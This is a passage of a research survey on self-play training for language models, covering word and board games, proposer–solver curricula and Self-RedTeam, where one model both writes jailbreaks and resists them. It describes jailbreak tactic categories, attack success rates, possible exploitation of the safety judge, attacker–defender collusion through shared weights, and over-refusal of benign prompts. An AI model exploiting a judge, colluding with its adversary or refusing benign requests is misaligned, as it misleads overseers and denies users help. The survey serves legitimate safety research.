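All of these rates describe machine judges. For evidence of cyclic preferences in people, the papers that propose preference self-play rely mostly on older work in psychology, especially Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments, and Munos and colleagues treat it as an open question whether individuals hold such preferences at all. The cycles measured in this setting may therefore be largely judging errors, and an equilibrium based on those errors would not obviously reflect what people want. Fitting a reward model would average out some of the errors. Swamy and colleagues saw signs of this when they randomly flipped a share of the preference labels. Their self-play method performed about as well as a reward model on some control tasks and noticeably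 worse on others.

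## Word games and problem setters: self-play for reasoning

Preference self-play relies on a judge that can be wrong about which answer is better. To improve a model's reasoning, developers have looked for contests that don't need such a judge. Some developers have two copies of a model play a game whose rules decide the winner. Others have one model write problems for another to solve, and check the answers by running a program or comparing the solver's answers with each other.

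### A word game with a hidden target

Adversarial Taboo is a conversation game between an attacker and a defender, in which the attacker has no harmful aim. The attacker receives a target word, such as "conversation", and tries to get the defender to say it without realizing it. The defender tries to work out the word and may announce one guess, which wins the game if it is right and loses it if it is wrong. The attacker loses by saying the word. If the turns run out first, the game is a tie. A program decides the result by searching the text for the word, its plural and its verb forms.

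*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this game in a method called SPAG. The winner's rewards add up to 1, the loser's to −1, and a tie gives both sides 0. Each turn's share of the total is 80% of the next turn's, because later remarks usually affect the outcome more. In a five-turn game, the last turn gets about 30% of the total and the first about 12%.

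The open models could not reliably follow the rules, so Cheng and colleagues first trained them to imitate GPT-4's games on 30,000 target words. They then ran three rounds of self-play on a list of about 50,000 words. In each round, a frozen copy of the model played both roles, and the new model learned to attack from games the attacker won and to defend from games the defender won. They left out the losing side's moves because learning from them made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability. SPAG is therefore closer to copying winners than to a full zero-sum contest. It is also vulnerable to disengagement, because an attacker that almost never won would have almost no games to learn from.

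The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model scored 49.2 on average across eight benchmarks before training, 50.2 after imitation, and 51.7, 52.2 and 52.6 after the three rounds of self-play. Part of that gain came from ordinary instruction data, which Cheng and colleagues mixed into the self-play rounds. With imitation followed by training on the same kind of data without self-play, the model reached 51.2, so self-play accounts for about 1.4 points. By the same comparison, self-play accounts for about one point for the 13-billion-parameter Baichuan-2 model.

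Cheng and colleagues credit the adversarial setup because models trained on two cooperative guessing games did worse, but the evidence is thin. Self-play on Twenty Questions raised the LLaMA-2 model from 46.4 to 47.8, nearly as large a gain as in the first round of Taboo, but from a lower starting point. Self-play on Guess-My-City lowered the score, probably because the topic is narrow, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. The games differ in vocabulary as well as in whether the players compete, and none of these comparisons uses a permanently frozen opponent.

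### Board and card games against copies

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared learning opponents with frozen ones. It trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a very small form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. One set of weights plays both sides, and a prompt specifies which side the model is on. The reward comes only at the end of a game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

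Many games favor one side, which distorts the training signal. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss −1, and the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, for an average reward of 0.4. SPIRAL keeps a running average for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward. A win by the first player then counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, while the second player gets 1.4 for a win and −0.6 for a loss. The model thus learns from doing better or worse than the average for its role.

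After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which had appeared in training. They also trained models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Model | Average before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
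| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models with more prior training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised the smallest base model's score to 43.4, almost the full gain. A tiny card game is unlikely to teach that much mathematics, so much of the improvement probably comes from learning to reason in an orderly way and finish with an answer, which the other two models could already do. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that reasoning habits transfer from games to mathematics. Late in training, the models worked case by case in 72% of the sampled games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations transferred less, appearing in 78%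 of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

Training against frozen opponents worked less well. A random player led to collapse, while two frozen language models allowed early progress followed by a plateau. Against one of them, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the learner won 0% of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The start resembles disengagement, but the plateau doesn't, because the learner still lost more than a third of its games at step 384 and so still had a signal. Its smaller gains on the reasoning tests fit overspecialisation better, and Liu and colleagues also say the learner had found exploitable strategies.

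In self-play, by contrast, the model won 51% to 52% of its games against its own copy from 16 steps earlier. That figure only compares the model with a recent version of itself, so it is weak evidence of progress. The benchmarks and the matches against outside opponents are better evidence, and the match results were mixed. A model trained only on negotiation beat Gemini-2.0-Flash in 39.1% of negotiation games, up from 15.6% before training, but the ordinary instruction-tuned model won 46.2% with no self-play.

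### Setting problems at the edge of ability

In proposer–solver training, a model writes its own exercises, so no one has to design a game. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes and solves short programming tasks. The solver must predict a program's output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Running each proposed program supplies the correct answer and lets the system check that the program works, is safe and always gives the same output.

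R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to mathematics without any outside check. A proposer and a solver start from the same base model and take turns training while the other is frozen. The solver answers each new problem several times. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, set out the proposer's reward for a problem q:

reward(q) = min(s, 1 − s) − λ · (share of the batch that resembles q)

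Here s is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer, and λ weights the repetition penalty. With ten answers, the first term is 0 if all agree, reaches its maximum of 0.5 if five agree, and is 0.1 if all differ.

The proposer is therefore only partly an adversary. It gains by making an easy problem harder, but a problem that nobody can solve earns it little or nothing. It therefore also gains by making such a problem easier, which helps the solver too. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents in a similar loop, describes the feedback as "symbiotic". The reward is highest when the contest is even, as in the mildest setting of Cartlidge's virulence formula, under which his populations learned least.

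In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a reward in Absolute Zero that peaks at a 50% solve rate. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. The effect is small, but it suggests that aiming for a 50% solve rate is not what makes these systems work.

R-Zero uses the solver's own majority vote as the answer key, which can be wrong. If the solver gives the correct answer three times out of ten, the same wrong answer six times, and something else once, the wrong answer becomes the label. Training then reinforces that answer and makes the correct one less likely. The proposer receives a reward of 0.4 for the problem, close to the maximum of 0.5, which trains it to write more problems like it. A badly worded problem that splits the solver evenly between two readings can receive the full 0.5.

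### How the problem setters stall

Several groups have found that proposer–solver training soon stops helping, but they measured different things, and the causes probably differ too.

Chae and colleagues tracked policy entropy, which measures how unpredictable a model's text is. When it is near zero, the model writes almost the same thing every time. Entropy fell during Absolute Zero training in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the smaller model, it fell more slowly when the proposer was frozen. Chae and colleagues suggest that updating both roles doubles the pressure on the shared weights. This is plausible, but freezing the proposer also removes half the updates, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a learning opponent.

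The contest may not be the cause. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, trained a single model on school mathematics with no proposer, and its entropy dropped from 0.59 to 0.10 within 100 steps. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever has earned reward. This is closer to a population losing its variation under strong selection than to disengagement or collusion. It can have the same result as disengagement, however, because when a solver's sampled answers are all alike, they all receive the same reward.

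The narrowing also limits what a high score means. Chae and colleagues found that Absolute Zero models beat their base models when allowed a few attempts at each problem, but the base models did better when allowed many, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Still, the pattern suggests that training made the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve.

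Li and colleagues describe a "diversity illusion" in R-Zero. Its repetition penalty fell during training, which suggested that the problems were becoming more varied, but two broader measures of repetition rose. The penalty compares only the wording of problems in the same batch, so a proposer can avoid it by returning to problems from earlier rounds, or by changing the story while keeping the method of solution. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits becomes one about cars and wheels.

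Returning to earlier problems is literally cycling, though perhaps not the kind seen in rock-paper-scissors. An old problem should stop earning the proposer a reward once the solver has learned it. If the problem still earns a reward, the solver has either forgotten the method or never settled on an answer. The second is quite possible when the label comes from a vote.

The remedy, R-Diverse, keeps a memory of past problems and penalizes new ones that resemble them. It translates each problem into a short program before comparing, so changing only a problem's story no longer counts as variety. It also mixes old problems into the solver's training to limit forgetting. Evolutionary computing similarly keeps stores of past opponents. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6 before training. After three rounds, it averaged 49.1 with R-Zero and 50.7 with R-Diverse.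 R-Diverse reached 52.6 after five rounds, whereas R-Zero typically levels off or declines after three.

Dineen and colleagues found that most of the narrowing happens even earlier, between the first and second rounds. They ran a version of R-Zero for five rounds, using the proposer's stated answer as the label instead of the majority vote. Between the first two rounds, the solver's average accuracy on new problems rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter pair and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8-billion-parameter pair. The system keeps only problems with a score between 0.3 and 0.7, and by the fifth round only 6.4% of the larger proposer's problems fell in that range.

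This is the clearest case of disengagement among these systems. It is not collusion, because the proposer's reward is low when every problem is easy for the solver. The measurements also fit poorly with Dineen and colleagues' explanation that the proposer settles on templates that reliably produce errors or disagreement. If the proposer had done so, the solver's scores should have stayed near one half.

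Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary, chosen anew for each batch. A proposer that relies on fixed phrases must keep finding other ways to write problems. With 25% blocked, the share of usable problems from the larger proposer rose to 17.6%, and its solver's average on six benchmarks rose from 39.4 to 43.8. The smaller solver improved from 38.3 to 39.3 with 15% blocked but dropped to 36.5 with 25% blocked. Each figure averages three runs, and some benchmarks are very noisy, so the smaller solver's one-point gain is weak evidence of improvement.

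Dineen and colleagues also took the final problems from the larger proposer, kept those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on them. It scored 41.3 on seven benchmarks when the problems had been written with vocabulary dropout, compared with 38.2 when they had been written without it. This is better evidence that variety helps, because neither the original solver nor wrong labels could affect the comparison.

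### When the data hold nothing new

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, offer a more general account: self-play stops helping once its data contain nothing new that the model can learn. After each round they fit a small language model to that round's problems and answers. They then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text:

gain = (average prediction loss on the new round) − (average prediction loss on the previous round)

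In a 15-round run of R-Zero, the gain reached zero at round 3. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9. Entropy, reward variance and two measures of textual variety did not clearly predict the decline. Wang and colleagues propose stopping once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds.

A signal one round before the peak is useful, but the measure does not show whether the cause is stagnation or collapse. If the small model fits perfectly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. Suppose the problems collapse from four kinds in equal shares to only one of those kinds in the next round. The divergence is log 4, the entropy falls by log 4, and the gain is zero. The gain is also zero if the problems stagnate and the next round repeats all four kinds in equal shares.

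The measure can also miss cycling. If a proposer alternates between two kinds of problem, its text differs from the previous round's each time, so the gain stays high even though nothing is new. Random nonsense would score well for the same reason. Wang and colleagues report the same relation between gain and accuracy in five other methods, but a high gain alone is weak evidence that a model is still learning anything useful.

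### Do verified outcomes protect games?

Dineen and colleagues suggest that board games avoid these stalls because their rules verify the outcome. A chess player can only make a position hard by finding one that is hard, while a problem setter may confuse the solver with bad wording. The evidence partly supports this. With Li and colleagues' settings of 5 proposer updates and 15 solver updates per round, R-Zero's usual three good rounds amount to 60 updates. SPIRAL trained for 400 steps, although the comparison is rough because batch sizes and tasks differ.

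Absolute Zero is a more useful comparison because it is also a proposer–solver system but checks answers by running code. Chae and colleagues gave 800 of its problems, sampled from different stages of training, to both the trained model and its untrained base model. Later problems were harder, whereas in Dineen and colleagues' R-Zero runs, problems became easier for the current solver. Verification may therefore help keep a curriculum difficult. It did not preserve variety, since entropy fell in Absolute Zero as well.

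Self-play on games can also fail because of how training uses the results, even when every result is verified correctly. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate averages for each role, the reasoning that SPIRAL's models wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% around step 150. With the averages restored, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. Even this stable version reached a plateau in longer runs. Tic-tac-toe illustrates this kind of limit, because two perfect players always draw and the reward is then always zero.

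Vocabulary dropout is further evidence that verification is not the whole explanation, because it improved the larger solver without checking any answers. But it did not make the proposer's answers more accurate. With or without dropout, the share of correct answers fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last. An outside verifier would address those errors, but a proposer could still keep writing the same correct problem.

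## One model as both attacker and defender: Self-RedTeam

Safety training again relies on a fallible judge, because no program can settle whether an answer is harmful in the way that game rules or program runs can settle who won a contest. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one model both to write jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and to resist them, a method they call Self-RedTeam. Developers more commonly collect attacks on a finished model, retrain it on those attacks, and then look for new ones. In Self-RedTeam, both roles learn at every step from exchanges the model has just had with itself.

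### One round of training

A round starts with a seed prompt. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 of them from WildJailbreak, a synthetic safety dataset. Half are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, and half are benign but similar in form, such as a request for a program that reads public files. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go straight to the defender so that it still trains on unaltered requests.

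The attacker is instructed to disguise a harmful seed while keeping its intent, or to make a benign seed look like a jailbreak while keeping it harmless. It reasons privately and then writes the new prompt. The same model, now given the defender's instructions, receives only that prompt, reasons privately, and responds. Each role's reasoning is hidden from the other role and from the judge.

The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second fixed amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. The paper leaves the two amounts as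 symbols.

| Prompt | Response | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Self-RedTeam also uses two smaller rewards that are not part of the zero-sum game. The attacker and the defender each earn one for keeping their reasoning and their answer in the required format. The attacker earns the other when the judge gives its rewritten prompt the same label as the seed prompt, which keeps some of the prompts benign.

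The update then compares each sample's reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, only with those of other samples in the same role. A single gradient step on the shared weights makes both above-average attacks and above-average defences more likely. SPIRAL similarly keeps a separate average for each side of a board game, and Liu and colleagues found the separation critical for learning from opposite rewards. A run stops after 200 steps, which takes two to four hours on four GPUs.

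Reinforcement learning alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. The full method therefore mixes in conventional fine-tuning on 30,000 answers that the original model wrote to ordinary requests.

### Why an equilibrium would be safe

Liu and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about a simpler game, in which the attacker may send any prompt. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and always 0 for a flat refusal. By the theorem, the defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every possible prompt, including those the equilibrium attacker never sends.

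The proof takes three steps:

1. The defender could refuse everything and earn 0. At equilibrium it can't gain by changing its strategy, so its average reward must already be at least 0.
2. Suppose the defender responds unsafely to some prompt. The attacker could send only that prompt, and the defender's average would drop to −1.
3. The attacker would therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. No such prompt exists.

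"Safe" here means that the judge would call the response safe, so a harmful answer that fools the judge counts as safe under the theorem. The theorem also assumes that both sides have reached an equilibrium, and the proof gives no reason to expect that training will produce one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this second limit.

The proof has two smaller gaps. First, it treats the defender's response to a prompt as fixed, whereas a language model samples its answers. A defender that answered some prompt unsafely 40% of the time and earned the full reward of 1 otherwise would average 0.2 on that prompt, so the attacker would have no reason to switch to it. Second, the extra rewards for format and faithful rewriting break the zero-sum structure. Liu and colleagues reinterpret these rewards as limits on which strategies each side may use, and say the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of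 the limits forbids the defender from refusing benign prompts, which rules out the always-refusing defender in step 1. Substituting a defender that refuses harmful prompts and gives harmless answers to the others would repair the proof.

### How much safer the defenders became

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and an "abliterated" copy of that Llama model with most of its tendency to refuse removed. The table gives attack success rates in percent on two sets of disguised harmful prompts. The defender-only models had the same kind of reinforcement learning, but on fixed prompts with no attacker. Both trained versions include the conventional fine-tuning.

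| Model | WildJailbreak: original | Defender-only | Self-play | HarmBench: original | Defender-only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 26.5 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 27.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama 8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 25.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama 8B, abliterated | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 65.4 | 26.0 | 22.1 |

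Self-play made every model considerably safer. The paper's headline reduction of up to 95% matches Llama's result on a less demanding test, where its attack success rate (ASR) for plain harmful requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

Self-play's advantage over defender-only training depends on the test. On WildJailbreak, self-play led by 4.5 to 19.2 points. These prompts come from the same dataset as the training seeds, though from a part where the prompts are already disguised. On HarmBench, whose attacks come from many other methods, self-play led by at most 3.9 points and was slightly behind on two models. The paper's main text presents this comparison for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of the more favorable cases.

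Self-play's advantage over defender-only training was larger without the conventional fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's attack success rate on HarmBench was 7.6% after self-play and 13.2% after defender-only training. Both methods also lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval, from 33.4% to 20.7% with self-play and to 22.9% with defender-only training. The fine-tuning therefore recovers ordinary usefulness but makes the model somewhat less safe.

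The comparison also lacks a control in which a frozen attacker rewrites the same seeds. The defender-only runs apparently used the seeds unchanged, so those defenders never trained on rewritten prompts. The control would show how much of the gain comes from training on rewritten prompts and how much requires an attacker that learns.

The models remained vulnerable to attackers that adapt to their replies. PAIR, in which an attacking model refines one prompt over repeated attempts, succeeded 21.8% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 10.8% of the time after training. X-Teaming is a multi-turn attack that splits a harmful request into innocent-looking steps. Liu and colleagues ran it on 50 harmful behaviours, with ten attack plans for each behaviour, over three turns.

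| Model | X-Teaming ASR before | X-Teaming ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen 7B | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 76% | 66% |

The 7-billion-parameter model improved by four behaviours out of 50. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, so the defender never practises noticing a request that builds up across a conversation. This overspecialisation comes more from the rules of the game than from the attacker or the defender.

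The defender lost often early in training, but its rate of harmless responses later settled near 100%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had reached the safe region their theorem predicts, but an attacker that had stopped finding new attacks would produce the same curve. X-Teaming still succeeded on two thirds of behaviours against the best Qwen model, so the training attacker was missing many attacks that worked. That looks more like partial disengagement than an equilibrium, although the refusal reward may have preserved some training signal.

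### What a learning defender did to the attacker

The clearest evidence for co-training is that it made the attacks more varied. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a frozen defender. They then had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from late in training under each method into 35 known jailbreak tactics. With the frozen defender, 86.3% of attacks wrapped the request in a detailed story or context, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

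They summarize the spread of tactics with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each tactic's share. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common tactics that would have the same entropy. That number was 1.9 for the frozen defender and 4.6 for self-play.

A frozen defender never closes the gap that the attacker has found, so the attacker's best policy is to repeat one successful attack. A learning defender reduces the reward for that attack. The attacker trained against the frozen defender also became less faithful to its seeds, and the share of its rewrites that kept the seed's label dropped to around 60%. In one example, it turned unrelated seeds into requests for disinformation campaigns.

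Self-play still left the attacker with a narrow repertoire. Three tactics (playing the request down, adding context, and implying the harm without stating it) made up 82% of its sampled attacks. The sample comes from the last ten training steps, so it can't show whether the attacker cycled through tactics earlier in the run.

Liu and colleagues describe the trained attacker's attacks as genuinely novel because the original model predicted them less well than its own. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 8.62 on its own attacks and 24.74 on the trained attacker's. This is weak evidence of novelty because a model predicts its own writing unusually well, so almost any change in style would raise its perplexity. The trained attacker's attacks were only about 4% more varied in meaning than the untrained attacker's.

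### Did the models exploit the judge?

WildGuard supplied the training reward and also scored some of the tests, so part of the improvement could come from the model exploiting the judge. Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence against this.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model again with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and scored the result with WildGuard. The new version did better than the WildGuard-trained one on eight of eleven safety measures, tied on one, and did slightly worse on the two that measure answers to benign prompts. If the original gains had depended on quirks of WildGuard, they should have shrunk with the new judge.

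Other judges scored the adaptive attacks. A HarmBench classifier judged PAIR and AutoDAN (an attack that evolves readable prompts), and GPT-4o judged X-Teaming. The trained models did better against all three.

The remaining evidence is less convincing. Liu and colleagues say that Self-RedTeam improves on all four of the benchmarks they cite that come with their own labels. But those labels describe the prompts, so each response still has to be judged for compliance. And on one of the four, StrongREJECT, Llama's rate of safe responses fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

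Together, the first two kinds of evidence make it unlikely that the models merely learned WildGuard's particular mistakes, but they don't rule out mistakes that several judges share. The safety evaluations also sent only the first 512 tokens of each answer to the classifier, so it would have missed any harmful material after that point.

### Would a defender that refuses everything win?

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, object that the theorem's equilibria include one with a useless defender that refuses everything. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts on which no response can earn the defender more than 0, such as plainly malicious requests. The defender then can't do better than the 0 it earns by refusing. The attacker can't do better either, because refusal earns the defender exactly 0 whatever the prompt, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

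An ideal defender, at the other extreme, refuses malicious prompts and answers the rest as helpfully as possible. The attacker's best strategy is again to send only malicious prompts, so the defender again earns 0, even though it treats ordinary users very differently from the first defender. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that convergence would not guarantee a useful model, and they are right about the game in the theorem.

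The rewards Self-RedTeam actually uses are different, because refusing a benign prompt lowers the defender's reward. With both reward sizes set to 1 and half of the prompts benign, a defender that always refuses earns 2 on the harmful half and 0 on the benign half, for an average of 1. The ideal defender averages 2. Even if the attacker turned every benign seed it received into a harmful prompt, a quarter of all prompts would still reach the defender as plain benign ones. Always refusing would then average 1.5, still less than 2.

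Always refusing is therefore not an equilibrium of this contest. The rewards in the table support a stronger result than the published theorem. An ideal defender earns the maximum reward of 2 on every prompt, so a defender at equilibrium must also average 2. If it averaged less on any prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt. At equilibrium, the defender must refuse every prompt the judge labels harmful and harmlessly answer every prompt it labels benign. The argument holds for any positive reward sizes, as long as the attacker can send any prompt. It leaves out the format and rewriting rewards, and it still assumes convergence.

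A defender can't always tell whether a disguised prompt is harmful. Let p be the probability that it is, and suppose that answering a harmful prompt always produces a harmful answer. Refusing then earns an average reward of 2p, and answering earns 2 − 4p. Refusing is better when p is above one third, so the defender should refuse even when a prompt is more likely to be benign than harmful, if p is between one third and one half.

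The experiments show signs of this. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of benign prompts that looked like attacks, down from 98.4%, but still answered 98.5% of plain benign ones. With private reasoning and the conventional fine-tuning, its answer rate on the attack-like prompts recovered to 93.6%. The abliterated model recovered less, to 80.6%, while the Qwen models stayed above 96%. The objection is much weaker against the method than against the theorem, but over-refusal is still a real drawback of the training.

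Latent adversarial training, a safety method that perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, did far worse on this measure. In a separate comparison, Llama went from answering 92.4% of plain benign prompts to 0.4% after this training.

### How shared weights can weaken the attacker

The second objection concerns collusion. A zero-sum payoff normally removes the incentive to collude, but La Malfa and colleagues argue that shared weights can still reduce the pressure on the defender, because every training update for the defender also changes the attacker.

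Let r be the defender's reward, a the attacker's prompt and d the defender's response. Leaving out the penalties and the extra rewards, the two roles push the weights in the directions

g_D = E[ r · ∇ log π(d|a) ]

g_A = −E[ r · ∇ log π(a) ]

where ∇ log π gives the change in the weights that most quickly makes a piece of text more likely. When the defender resists an attack, r is positive. The update then makes its response more likely and the attacker's prompt less likely. When an attack succeeds, r is negative and both changes reverse.

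Now suppose the model takes a small step, of size η, in the defender's direction alone. Measured against the defender as it was before the step, the attacker's expected reward changes by about

η · (g_A · g_D)

where the dot between the two directions is their inner product, which is positive when they point roughly the same way and negative when they point roughly opposite ways. If it is negative, training the defender makes the attacker worse at its job. With separate weights, the defender's step leaves the attacker unchanged.

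La Malfa and colleagues expect the two directions to conflict, leaving the model a mediocre attacker and a mediocre defender. They call this self-consistency, meaning that the model learns to avoid writing prompts it already resists and never looks for stronger ones. The algebra proves only that the roles can interfere. The sign and size of the interference depend on the model, and a large network might use the role instructions to keep the two skills mostly separate.

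The Llama attackers provide some direct evidence of interference. In a sample of 4,527 rewriting requests from the second half of training, Llama refused 25.3%, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's known tendency to refuse too much, which shared weights can pass on to the attacker. They also note that the abliterated model refused only 7.2%. But before training, that model gave a safe response to only 1.4% of the toxic prompts in one benchmark, so it had little tendency to refuse, and much of the 7.2% probably came from the defender's training. An attacker that refuses lets the defender win easily, so this is a mild form of collusion even though neither role was rewarded for cooperating.

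*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) also reports that the two roles' gradient updates conflict when they act on the same weights. With separate weights for each role, the average cosine between the updates was about −0.00008, which is not significantly different from zero. A value near zero is expected because the updates then change different parameters, so the conflict under shared weights is more informative.

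### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose a remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which freezes the base model and trains two adapters, one for each role. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. The largest version adds about 250 million weights to a model of 14 billion. This takes far fewer resources than training a second full model, which is how AdvGame and some other systems keep the roles separate. With separate adapters, the defender can affect the attacker only through the rewards that its responses produce.

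To compare the methods, La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to disguise. They tested the attacks on the original Qwen model and then on the other method's defender, in cross-play. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response gave substantive harmful help.

| Attacker | Target | ASR, 3B | ASR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Original model | 35% | 24% |
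| Self-RedTeam | ABS defender | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The ABS attackers were clearly stronger, which fits the claim that shared weights hold the attacker back. However, some of the gap at 3 billion parameters arose because, according to GPT-5.4's review of the transcripts, the Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice about improving a prompt instead of an actual prompt.

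La Malfa and colleagues also conclude from the last two rows that the Self-RedTeam defender is markedly more permissive. That doesn't follow, because the two defenders faced different attackers, and the ABS attacker was stronger against the original model too. It is fairer to compare each defender with the original model under the same attacks. At 3 billion parameters, the Self-RedTeam defender reduced the ABS attacker's success by about half, while the ABS defender reduced the Self-RedTeam attacker's by two thirds. At 7 billion, the reductions were a quarter and a third. This suggests a small advantage for the ABS defender, but the reduction of a third was a fall from 9% to 6%, which is only three responses in 100.

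Which defender does better on standard safety tests depends on model size. La Malfa and colleagues report seven measures of how well each defender handles harmful prompts. At 3 billion parameters, ABS did better on all seven. At 7 billion, each method led on three and they tied on one. At 14 billion, Self-RedTeam led on five. Its ASR was 5.6% on HarmBench's disguised attacks, compared with 9.3% for ABS, and 66.1% on WildJailbreak, compared with 70.6%. ABS led on the other two, StrongREJECT and a set of prompts that tell the model to act as a persona without rules.

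If shared weights seriously reduced the pressure on the defender, separate weights should help at every model size. Perhaps larger models have enough capacity to keep the roles apart even with shared weights. Or perhaps a small adapter limits how much a large defender can learn, which would hide the benefit of a stronger attacker. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because ABS changes both the separation of the roles and the number of trainable weights. Comparing two adapters with one adapter that plays both roles would isolate the effect of separation.

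The Self-RedTeam models also look much weaker in these tests than in the original paper. For the 3-billion-parameter model, La Malfa and colleagues measured an ASR of 88.5% on WildJailbreak, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 53.9%. The untrained model also had a higher ASR, at 94.9% instead of 86.6%, so the test conditions must have differed, and comparisons within each paper are safer than comparisons between them.

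ABS is also less stable. One adapter for the 7-billion-parameter model worked after 50 steps but had collapsed by step 100, when it complied with only 3.2% of plain benign requests and its measured ASR reached 100% on two tests. Collapsed adapters typically produce rows of exclamation marks. If this one did too, the 100% is the judge's error, because those outputs are not harmful.

### Keeping past failures in training

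In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about shared weights. Their method, Safety Self-Play (SSP), also trains one model in both roles, but it adds a memory of past failures. An external language model scores each response from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful request. The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4, and the defender's is 1 minus that.

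Whenever the defender does badly, the attack goes into a pool. So does any harmful goal for which the attacker fails to write an effective prompt. Later training steps draw from the pool according to a priority:

priority = (1 − last reward) + c · √(ln N / (n + 1))

N is the number of items in that part of the pool, n is how often the model has replayed the item, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favors items the model still does badly on, and the second favors items it has rarely replayed. After each replay, the system updates the item's reward and removes the item once that reward reaches a threshold.

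Wang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against six types of attack. The average attack success rate was 77.7% without any defence and 2.0% with the full method. The rate rose to 4.2% when replayed items were chosen without the priority rule, 5.1% when replay was removed, and 6.2% when separate models replaced the shared one. The last result is evidence against separating the roles, though it does not show whether sharing helped or whether the separate models simply learned less from the same training.

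Replay only partly addresses forgetting. An attack that still works stays in the pool, so the defender keeps training against it even if the attacker has stopped generating it. But the attack leaves the pool once the defender resists it, and nothing checks whether the defender can still resist it a hundred steps later.

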